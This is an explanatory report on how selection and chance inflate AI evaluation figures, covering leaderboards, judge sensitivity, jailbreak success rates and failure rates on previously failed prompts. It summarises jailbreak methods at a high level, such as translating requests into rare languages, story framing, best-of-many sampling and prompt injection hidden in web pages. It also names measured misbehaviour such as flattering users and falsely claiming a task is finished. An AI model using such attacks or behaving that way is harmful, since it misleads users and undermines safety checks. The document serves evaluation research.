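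Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the winner's curse, the amount luck adds to the top score, on public leaderboards of language models. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks, ranked the models again and recorded how far each new winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled the result to the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, two of 173 models shared the lead at 79.2%, and they estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to that score. Of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025, 7 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

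If all 173 models were equally good and their errors were independent, Messing's formula would give an excess of nearly 5 points. The actual estimate is much lower, probably because few of the models are close enough to the top to win by luck. The models are also tested on the same items, so an easy set of tasks raises all their scores.

Xu and colleagues checked their correction by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The top model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. The same selection effect lowers scores near the bottom of a leaderboard, so the worst model's failure rate is probably too high.

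An analyst can also pick the worst of many subgroups within one model's results. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) points out that when auditors examine many explanations for a model's errors, the strongest pattern may arise by chance. In samples from two public benchmarks, an existing search tool found groups of questions with high error rates, but the paper's own stricter method confirmed none of the patterns it tested. In simulations without any real patterns, however, the stricter method could report more false patterns than a standard statistical correction did.

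But a larger test doesn't reduce every kind of error. Messing considers Llama 4, whose developer tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and published only the best. On a sample of 4,676 votes, picking the best of 27 equal variants would add about 45 points to the chosen variant's score on the site's Elo scale. Replacing the voters with one AI judge and one set of instructions would raise that excess to 56 points. With 3,464 votes per model, the excess falls to a projected 10 points for human voters but only to 41 for the single judge, because more votes don't average out the judge's quirks.

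### Sources of chance error in AI tests

#### Random outputs

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified without changing anything between runs. For each agent and temperature, the best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. At temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most probable word, the standard deviation between runs was still 1.0 to 1.8 points. Small differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change an early word, and the agent may then take a different approach to the whole task. If M is 1, as Wang found, the standard deviation should be roughly 1.2 to 1.5 points at these scores, close to what Bjarnason and colleagues observed.

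Results on individual tasks vary much more than overall scores. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of AI web development, the same model run twice at temperature 0 got different results on 113 of 980 tasks. In one project, its success rate was 30% in the first run and zero in the second. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) found that an agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, while its overall score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9. A failure rate reported for one alarming task should therefore usually fall further on a re-test than one reported for a whole benchmark.

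Refusals vary too. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small models, five times at each of several temperatures. The judge's verdict changed at least once on 5–12% of prompts at temperature 0, depending on the model, and on 13–24% at temperature 1. The verdicts were least stable on requests for copyrighted text, where it is less clear what counts as harm.

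#### The choice of prompts

A benchmark contains one of many sets of questions its designers could have written, and a model may happen to do badly on that set. Wang separates this error from the error caused by random variation in the model's answers, and notes that running the same questions again does not reveal it. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Messing found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty in the average score. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the instructions.

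#### The judge and its instructions

Wording can matter much more when it changes how a judge decides. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests and had one AI judge mark the same responses under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The measured rate of harmful responses for one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across the six models, the gap between the highest and lowest rates averaged 13.4 percentage points.

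Messing's results on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, are compatible with Zhang's, even though the wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5% of the uncertainty in Messing's average score. That figure covers only effects that all three judges shared. Another 12.4% came from wording that affected the judges differently, which Zhang's experiment with one judge would also pick up. Zhang's requests also included 100 about copyright, where the harmful-response rate moved by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Changing the instructions is likely to matter most where the definition of harm is disputed.

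Disagreement between judges was the largest source of error on AILuminate. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty, and disagreements about particular responses added 16.7%. The same judge can also give different verdicts on identical responses. Larsen found 154 prompts to which the model Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same response five times, and the judge gave mixed verdicts on 9 of them. For Llama 3.1, this happened on 1 of 643 prompts.

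#### Question format and scaffolding

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three kinds of scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and organises its work. Scaffolding explained 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended form changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points, though the two forms also used different scoring methods.

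Scaffolding has a small effect on average, but its effect on individual models can be large. One scaffold split each question into parts for separate copies of the model and often lost the multiple-choice options. On a test of whether models flatter their users, that scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The effect can be larger still on software tasks. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with another, a gap several times larger than any they found between repeated runs.

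#### Server conditions and faulty tasks

An agent can fail because its computer runs out of memory or time. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed by 6 points between the least and most generous computing resources. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

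Faulty tasks can also produce failures. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the agents' ranking. A fall in the failure rate after such a repair isn't regression to the mean, because the test has changed.

### What a re-test can reveal

A re-test corrects only for the sources of error that it samples again. The 50 jailbreaks in the earlier example were equally likely to work on every request, so any repeat of the test would bring the winner down to 20%. If instead each jailbreak suited some requests much better than others, with an M of 1, and different jailbreaks suited different requests, half of the variance in a jailbreak's score would come from the choice of requests and half from random outputs. Running the winner again on the same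 50 requests would then lower its success rate from 33% to only about 26 or 27%. On 50 new requests, it should fall to 20%.

If the model and the judge were deterministic, running the same requests again would give 33% every time. But the winner would still have come first because of a lucky set of requests, and its rate would still fall to 20% on new ones. Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't necessarily make a selected figure more trustworthy. On a test of predicting what computer code does, Wang found that randomness in the answers caused most of the error at temperature 0.8 and the choice of questions caused most of it at 0.2, while the total error stayed about the same.

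Some agents come close to this deterministic case. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran an agent based on OpenAI's Astra model five times on 50 computer tasks. The agent fully completed 42 tasks every time, 2 tasks four times and 6 tasks never. If a tester reran only the tasks that failed in one run, about 94% of them would fail again, which corresponds to an M of about 0.08. In *AgentLens* (2026), by contrast, a mid-range model passed 15 of 32 test cases in all five runs, failed 1 in all five and had mixed results on the other 16. Many of its failures from a single run could disappear on an exact repeat.

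Repeating a judge's work has the same limitation. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that running a judge again with the same instructions measures only its random variation, not any error caused by the wording. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) examined AI ratings of how appropriately language learners express themselves. Repeated ratings agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but reliability fell to 0.74 when Kishore also counted differences between instructions and between judging models as error.

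Published margins of error often omit some sources of variation too. The margins on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard came from repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffolding, the margins overlapped for all 16 pairs.

How much of an excess should remain on a re-test therefore depends on how broadly the claim is meant to apply. Gringras estimated the reliability of a model's combined score on the four safety benchmarks at 0.25, so a model picked for an extreme score should keep only a quarter of its excess on a comparable set of tests. But the estimate is based on six models and four benchmarks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so the data are compatible with the excess vanishing or mostly remaining.

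## Jailbreak success rates

Choosing the best of many attacks is only one of the choices that can raise a published jailbreak rate. Researchers may also let the attack try each request many times, keep the most harmful response, use a lenient judge, and highlight the result from the model on which the attack did best. A later test that changes any of these choices will often give a lower rate. The drop is regression to the mean only if chance errors raised the original rate and don't recur in the new test.

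### From search to headline

Chouldechova and colleagues trace how one attack got a published success rate of 89% against the model Llama 2 13B. The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Its developers tried 49 settings and collected eight responses under each, for a total of 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the response it rated most harmful, and a separate judge decided whether that response was a success. The developers compared their 89% with 31% for an older attack, for which they had judged only one response per request.

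High values enter this rate when the scoring model keeps the best of 392 responses. If each response independently has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would therefore have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives a milder example, in which a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts.

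Extra attempts don't cause regression to the mean by themselves. Anyone who repeats the whole procedure with 392 fresh responses should get roughly 89% again. A tester who allows only one response per request should get a much lower rate, because this cuts the attempt budget, the number of responses an attack may collect for each request.

To see how much the number of attempts matters, Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models 49 times under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests but raised the chance from zero to slightly above zero on others, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

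On a different set of 160 requests, asking Llama 2 7B each unmodified request 50 times at a high temperature succeeded at least once for 83% of them. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 attempts each, had reported success rates of 88% for the best jailbreak and 31% for unmodified requests asked once. The judges differed, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, but most of that jailbreak's apparent advantage could come from its extra attempts.

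Researchers also choose among versions of an attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 versions of an attack that hides requests in a code. On 100 requests to the model Mistral 7B, the best version succeeded 81% of the time and the average version 15.9%. For an attack in which another model keeps revising the request, the best of nine versions succeeded 69% of the time and the average version 39.7%.

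Most of these gaps reflect real differences between versions. With 100 requests per version, chance error makes up only about 1% of the variance among the 36 versions and 7% among the nine. On a re-test with new requests, the 81% rate should therefore fall by about 1 point and the 69% rate by about 2. Another team may still get a far lower rate by using a weaker version, but that would not be a re-test of the same version.

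The best version's rate can also understate the danger. For each of the 100 requests, at least one of the 36 versions succeeded, so an attacker willing to try them all can do better than 81%.

Judges also make random errors, and keeping only the highest-scoring of many responses favors those the judge wrongly flagged. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a set of 100 harmless responses has a 63% chance of producing at least one apparent success. Judging the same response again would probably correct a random error, but not one the judge makes consistently.

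In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) accepted an attack prompt as soon as a judge called one response harmful, then had the judge assess it again up to ten times. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, with one attack dropping from 96% to 80%. The rates didn't fall when the judge was set to give the same verdict every time, so the judge's randomness caused the whole drop.

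But requiring ten verdicts in a row is also a stricter criterion. A response that the judge flags 90% of the time would pass only 35% of the time, even if nobody had selected it. Monteuuis and colleagues found stronger evidence of lucky selection when they accepted only prompts that had already succeeded ten times in a row. Under the ten-verdict criterion, these prompts had success rates 12 to 30 percentage points higher than prompts accepted after one success. These figures are rough because the test set contained only 10 requests.

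The last selection happens when a headline reports the strongest pairing of attack and model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested eight attacks on three models, giving 24 success rates per judge. Under one judge, the rates averaged 26.8%, and the highest was 100%, for persuasive rewording against Vicuna 7B. The 24 rates differ so widely that chance error from using only 50 requests makes up about 4% of their variance. By the beta-binomial formula, the pairing that scored 100% should score about 97% on another 50 requests of the same kind.

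### How far the judge and the budget can move a rate

Changes of judge or budget produced much larger shifts in the same experiments. The three models were Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, all with openly available weights, and each attack used the same 50 harmful requests. The experiments compared three judging procedures:

- Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of refusals.
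- A trained classifier gives each response a risk score.
- A larger model, Qwen3 30B, follows written instructions to check whether the response refuses, and how specific and convincing it is.

One attack translates requests into languages that are rare in training data. Its measured success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under Qwen3. Many responses were neither refusals nor helpful answers. In 31 of 50 responses, Vicuna just translated the request back into English.

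The drop from 96.0% to 2.7% isn't regression to the mean, because the judges scored responses from the same set. The records leave some doubt about which response each judge scored when an attack produced several. Which judge is stricter also depends on the attack. An attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story never succeeded according to the classifier, but succeeded 37.3% of the time according to Qwen3.

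Two attacks on Vicuna switched rank when the number of responses allowed per request changed. The story attack succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each, while an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both were limited to five responses, the story attack rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. If every request had the same 32% chance of success, the story attack would have reached 85% in five attempts, so some requests were probably much harder than others. The rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one, which may explain part of its fall.

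Llama 2 7B then answered each unmodified request 100 times. With one response per request, no judge had counted any successes. With 100, the success rate was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3. One author's informal reading put it at about 42%. More responses per request and a lenient judge are enough to explain this rise on re-measurement.

The paper doesn't claim that any of these differences are statistically significant, and the full experiment wasn't repeated to measure how much the rates vary. Qwen3's verdicts also weren't checked against independent human labels, so its lower rates aren't necessarily correct. A 93-point gap over 150 cases is very unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could easily change the order of two attacks whose results differ by only a few requests.

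### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing success rates is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each test measures its quantity accurately. The 89% and 31% rates aren't comparable because the first describes the best of 392 responses and the second describes a single response. A fairer test would have used 392 of the 500 intermediate versions that the older attack generates for each request.

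Using the same judge for both rates doesn't guarantee accuracy. On average, the measured rate is:

measured rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

A judge's detection rate is the share of real successes it labels as successes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of failures it labels as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, their measured rates average 46% and 60%. A re-test with the same judge would reproduce this gap, however many requests it used.

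In one reported case, the choice of judge changed which of two models appeared more vulnerable. Under a rule-based judge, the same attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

The requests may not test what their authors intended either. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activity in the set of 160 supposedly harmful ones, and found that only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited. Replacing such requests with harmful ones would probably lower the success rates of all attacks, including those not selected for a high score.

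Chouldechova and colleagues call an attack's success rate in-sample when researchers measure it on the same requests they used to choose the attack. These rates are the most likely to regress to the mean, because any chance successes that helped the attack get chosen also count towards its rate.

### Attempts to repeat published results

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. GPT-4's full responses were generally vacuous or incoherent, and a supposed bomb recipe contained nothing an attacker could act on. The study then tested 37 jailbreaks on three models with 313 requests, and most scored well below the rates reported in the papers that introduced them.

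Much of the difference comes from the choice of judge. Souly and colleagues had human raters and several automated judges score the same 1,361 responses for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Keyword matching scored them 0.48 higher than the human raters did on average, and four other judges scored them 0.15 to 0.35 higher. The StrongREJECT judge, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* later imitated using Qwen3, scored them only 0.01 higher. Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse, so a judge that looks only for refusals will count many useless responses as successes.

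Their results also show the effect of selection within each request. On GPT-4o, the strongest single jailbreak scored 0.74 on average. Choosing the best of the 37 jailbreaks separately for each request raised the average to 0.95.

*GuidedBench* (2025) found an even larger gap. Some attacks had published success rates above 90%, but the best one reached only about 30% on its new requests, each with detailed scoring instructions. Because both the requests and the judge had changed, the size of the drop doesn't indicate how much regression contributed.

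Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, came much closer to a re-test. They had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks, then ran each on the dataset and target model from the original paper, with the original judge where feasible. On average, the success rate rose by 0.26 points. Changes for individual attacks ranged from a 16-point fall to a 20-point rise, and whether the rate rose or fell depended on how high the published rate had been. The averages in the table come from the individual results.

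| Published success rate | Number of attacks | Average published rate | Average re-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 15 | 95.3% | 92.0% |
| 75% to just under 90% | 8 | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Under 75% | 7 | 60.5% | 66.0% |

Regression to the mean predicts this pattern of high rates falling and low rates rising, but it isn't the only possible cause. A rate near 100% has almost no room to rise, so faults in the rebuilt attack can only lower it. Some of the rebuilt attacks were also better than the originals. The attack with the largest rise, from 68% to 88%, had been rebuilt with more reliable retries.

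An attack's success rate could depend heavily on how the agents rebuilt it. For five attacks, versions built from the paper alone averaged 66.5%, while versions built with the help of the original code averaged 86.3%. The published average was 77.0%.

Fang and colleagues also gave extra repairs to six attacks because their re-run success rates were more than 10 points below the published rates. They made no such correction to attacks that came out 10 points too high. The repairs reduced the six attacks' average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without them, the average across all 30 attacks would have been one or two points below the published rate instead of slightly above it.

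If each published rate came from 50 requests and the 30 attacks are the right reference population, chance error would account for about 1 point of the 3-point fall among the highest-rated attacks. If the attacks' developers also tried weaker, unpublished attacks, the population average is lower, so the expected fall is larger.

Rerunning the same jailbreak test seems to change the success rate little. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on a public jailbreak benchmark, puts the effect of randomness between runs at 1 to 3 percentage points at most. It also reports that one attack succeeded on 44% to 50% of requests to GPT-3.5, depending on the source of the requests. The attack's success rate on GPT models later fell to about 5%, probably because safety patches had changed the models.

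### What the MLCommons benchmark changes

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses separate requests to choose each attack's settings and to measure its success rate. Testers at MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tried different settings for each attack on about 15 requests and three models, and kept those with the highest success rates. They then measured the attacks on 264 other requests. Luck on the first set of requests may have led them to the wrong settings, but it can't inflate the published rate. One of the three models was also among the eight in the final test, so its result may still be too high.

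The benchmark reports an average over 11 attacks and eight open models rather than highlighting the most successful pairing of attack and model. It also compares each attack with the same request sent without a jailbreak, so that successes that needed no jailbreak aren't credited to the attack. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, a difference of 7.57 percentage points. The most effective category of attack, which uses role-play and templates, averaged 35.7%.

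The gap in an earlier version of the benchmark was 19.8 points. The MLCommons team warns against reading the smaller gap in the new version as evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. The three smaller models in the new version had an average gap of about 21 points, but several larger models with small or negative gaps lowered the overall figure.

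The benchmark's judge is still a serious weakness. On responses that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any large set of responses, even if all were safe. But it flagged only 18.65% of the responses to attacks, so it must have wrongly flagged safe responses less often in the benchmark than in the labelled set. Nobody can therefore use the published error rates to work out the true rate of unsafe responses.

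MLCommons also couldn't reproduce some of the success rates in the original papers. The reasons the team suggests include different definitions of success, different judges, newer models, and attacks that don't transfer well from the model they were optimised for.

### How much of the fall is regression

The table lists the main falls and what changed between the two rates.

| Attack or group of attacks | Earlier or higher rate | Later or lower rate | What changed |
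|---|---|---|---|
| 15 attacks published at 90% or more, from Fang and colleagues | 95.3% | 92.0% | Rebuilt code, some judges |
| Translation, from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* | 96.0% | 2.7% | Judge |
| Rewriting on Vicuna, from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* | 64% | 16% | Attempt budget, number of searches |
| One attack, from Monteuuis and colleagues | 96% | 80% | Ten harmful verdicts required instead of one |
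| Attacks with high published rates, from *GuidedBench* | Over 90% | About 30% at most | Requests, judge |
| Attack on GPT models, from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* | 44% to 50% | About 5% | Model, probably patched |

Each fall of more than 10 points came with a change of judge, criterion, budget, requests or model that could have lowered the success rate even of an attack that hadn't been selected for its high reported rate. Regression to the mean may also have contributed, but these comparisons can't isolate its effect. The results from Fang and colleagues come closest to doing so, with an average fall of about 3 points for attacks with very high published rates. Chance error explains perhaps 1 of those points, and faults in the rebuilt attacks could explain some or all of the rest.

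The evidence therefore supports attributing only about 1 to 3 percentage points of a fall in a typical published attack's success rate to regression. Regression could account for 10 points or more if the researchers tested dozens of similar attacks on about 50 requests and reported the best one, as in the best-of-many calculation. But few papers report how many attacks the researchers tried and discarded, so readers usually can't tell whether a published rate was selected this way.

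## Failure rates on prompts and scenarios chosen because models had failed on them

Developers often save the prompts that their models have failed on and use them to test later models, because a random sample of ordinary conversations contains very few failures. But failure rates on saved prompts can mislead in two ways. The model failed on some of the prompts by chance, so its failure rate on them will drop when somebody runs them again, which is regression to the mean. The prompts are also harder than what people usually ask, so even an accurate failure rate on them can be far higher than the rate in ordinary use.

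### Bad luck and hard prompts

In an invented example, a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts. Its developer runs millions of prompts once each and saves only the ones that produced a failure, so the measured failure rate on the saved prompts is 100%.

A developer who knows M, which is lower when the prompts differ more in risk, can use the beta-binomial formula to calculate the saved prompts' true failure rate. With an M of 1, the value Wang found for benchmark questions, the saved prompts should fail in (0.001 + 1) / (1 + 1), or about 50%, of fresh runs. With an M of 9, they should fail in only about 10%.

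If M is 1, the fall from 100% to 50% is regression to the mean. The difference between 50% and the 0.1% rate for ordinary prompts is real, and more re-tests will not remove it. These prompts are about 500 times as likely as an ordinary prompt to make the model fail.

The developer then tests a new model on the saved prompts. The table shows two possible successors, both of which fail at least as often as the old model in ordinary use.

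| Model | Failure rate on saved prompts | Failure rate on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, original runs | 100% | 0.1% |
| Old model, fresh runs | 50% | 0.1% |
| Successor with the same true rate on every prompt | 50% | 0.1% |
| Successor with unrelated weak spots | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the developer compares a new model with the old model's original 100% failure rate, the new model seems to fail half as often, even if both have the same true failure rates. Running the old model again on the same prompts corrects the comparison, because both models then fail half the time.

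A successor whose weak spots are unrelated to the old model's is harder to judge. It is better on the saved prompts, so it still fails less often on them than the old model does when the developer reruns it. But it fails on other prompts, which the developer never saved because the old model handled them well. Most real successors probably share some of their predecessor's weak spots, so they fall between this case and that of a successor with the same weak spots.

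A fair comparison therefore requires at least fresh runs of the old model. These runs show which model does better on the saved prompts. To find out which does better in ordinary use, the developer needs prompts chosen without regard to either model's failures.

### OpenAI's challenging prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, gives results for both challenging and ordinary prompts. The challenging prompts come from real conversations in which OpenAI's existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. On the harassment prompts, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822, so 17.8% of its responses broke OpenAI's policy.

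OpenAI also took recent, broadly representative conversations with GPT-5.4, had GPT-5.5 write a new final response to each, and labelled the new responses automatically. It estimated that GPT-5.5 would break the harassment policy in about 0.056% of turns, not counting the other safeguards around the model. The failure rate on the challenging prompts is more than 300 times as high.

Very little of that gap is regression to the mean. Any bad luck in the selection affected only the earlier models' answers, and GPT-5.5 wrote new answers. Running GPT-5.5 on the same prompts again should therefore give about 17.8%. Even with only 100 harassment prompts, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points. Harassment was the worst of GPT-5.5's nine categories, so singling it out may overstate the true rate a little, but by far less than 300-fold.

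Almost all the gap comes from the difference in prompts. Most ordinary conversations give a model no occasion to harass anyone, while the challenging set consists of cases where earlier models had trouble.

The gap varies a lot between kinds of failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares GPT-5.4's failure rates on the challenging prompts with its rates in real ChatGPT conversations after release. The table shows six of the paper's nine categories, with the ratio between the two rates.

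| Category | Failure rate on challenging prompts | Failure rate in production | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.0137% | about 1,230 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.0634% | about 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.0390% | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.1102% | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.0114% | – |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0046% | – |

The ratios range from 60 to more than 1,200, so no fixed divisor converts a failure rate on challenging prompts into a rate for ordinary use. The last two rows show that a perfect score doesn't mean failures never happen.

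According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI divides the result of one fairness test by 10 to estimate the bias to expect in ordinary use. The test compares a model's answers to users with typically male and typically female names. It uses over 600 prompts that often produced biased answers from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, and that OpenAI chose to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic. That ratio may have been about right for GPT-4o-mini, but it could be quite different for a newer model with different weaknesses.

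On the challenging prompts, GPT-5.1 failed more often than both GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in all eight categories where any of the three failed, according to figures from Williams and colleagues. In production, it failed more often than both in only three of those eight. This could be because the prompts came largely from GPT-5.1's failures, or because GPT-5.1 is generally weaker on hard requests. OpenAI describes the prompts as cases where its "existing models" fell short, which doesn't show which explanation is right.

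### Why the older model needs fresh runs

There are reasons besides chance to run the old model again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives new scores for GPT-5.5 beside those of its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the GPT-5.5 scores differ from those in the April card. The table gives these scores as failure rates. In the tests with simulated users, a program plays a difficult user over a long conversation.

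| Test | GPT-5.5, April card | GPT-5.5, July card | GPT-5.6 Sol, July card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour, challenging prompts | 2.1% | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Self-harm, challenging prompts | 4.1% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| Emotional reliance, simulated users | 1.9% | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| Mental health, simulated users | 1.9% | 18.0% | 0.9% |

Whether the new model looks better or worse depends on the baseline. On self-harm prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate of 5.5% looks worse than the April figure of 4.1%, but it is almost 3 points lower than GPT-5.5's rate in the July results. The same reversal occurs for emotional reliance. On violent illicit behaviour, the failure rate seems to have tripled since April, but it is hardly different from GPT-5.5's in July.

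These changes are too large and too consistent to be mostly chance. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time and that it uses recent versions of the older models, any of which could have changed the scores. The July figures for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 match the April figures to three decimal places, which suggests that OpenAI carried them over. If so, the table in the July card compares new runs of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 with old runs of the other models. It would be rash to conclude from it that GPT-5.5 was twelve times as likely as GPT-5.4 to mishandle a conversation about mental health.

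The harassment score of 0.822 can't be compared with a later one, because in July OpenAI merged harassment with hate to remove overlaps between the two. GPT-5.5 had no failures in the merged category. In April it had failed on 17.8% of the harassment prompts and 13.2% of the hate prompts. OpenAI had already traced the hate result to requests to translate offensive text, which its policy allows. Pooling two sets of prompts can't by itself reduce both failure rates to zero, so the prompts, the grader or the model must have changed too.

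For ordinary traffic, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would break the harassment policy in 8.6 of every 100,000 turns, compared with the April estimate of 56 for GPT-5.5. Most of that fall probably came from substantial changes OpenAI made to its method between the two estimates. When it applied the new method to both models, it found no significant difference in harassment.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) keeps the challenging prompts and repeats the warning that their error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. It also includes a jailbreak test whose prompts clearly favour the newer model. OpenAI told attacker models to find prompts that would jailbreak its past models, then ran those prompts on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the new GPT-6 Astra. The older models refused less often, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models.

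Half of the prompts in that test came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra. This makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the attacks, but it doesn't remove the bias if that attacker also aimed at older models. Astra still did better in a separate test that is fairer to the older models, because the attackers adapt to each model's answers over several turns.

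Another comparison in the September card uses 1,810 attacks from public competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The attackers hid instructions in web pages or files to try to take over an agent. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. The attacks date from the first half of 2026, before OpenAI released either model, so the selection probably didn't favour one over the other.

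### Conversations that users had flagged

OpenAI also tests factual accuracy on conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing errors. In its April results, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response and so has more chances to get one wrong.

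When users flag errors, they select for bad luck as well as for hard questions. If a model gets a date wrong one time in five, users can flag only the conversations in which it did so, but the same model will get the date right 80% of the time when it answers the question again. Evaluators should therefore never compare a new model with the flagged responses themselves, which all contain an error by definition. OpenAI instead compares the newer and older models' error rates on the same conversations.

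Since July, OpenAI has also measured how often a model repeats the specific error a user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors overall than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. Selection could explain part of the drop in repeated errors. If many of the flagged errors were GPT-5.5's, a successor that made just as many mistakes, but different ones, would still repeat fewer of them. This affects the overall error rate less, though that rate still covers only questions that had caused trouble before.

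In September OpenAI reported that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. It also warned more explicitly than before that error rates on flagged conversations should be much higher than in production, and that readers shouldn't treat them as the model's usual rate of false statements.

### Simulating a model's release

The estimates for ordinary traffic in these system cards come from a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next response, and another model labels it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or false claims about having finished a task. The share of responses with a given label is the forecast rate of that behaviour after release. Once the new model is in use, they label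 real conversations in the same way to check the forecast.

No prompt is chosen because a model failed on it, so there is no reason to expect the forecast rates as a group to fall when they are measured again. The forecasts can still be wrong because of chance, changes in how people use the model, or differences between the simulation and the real product.

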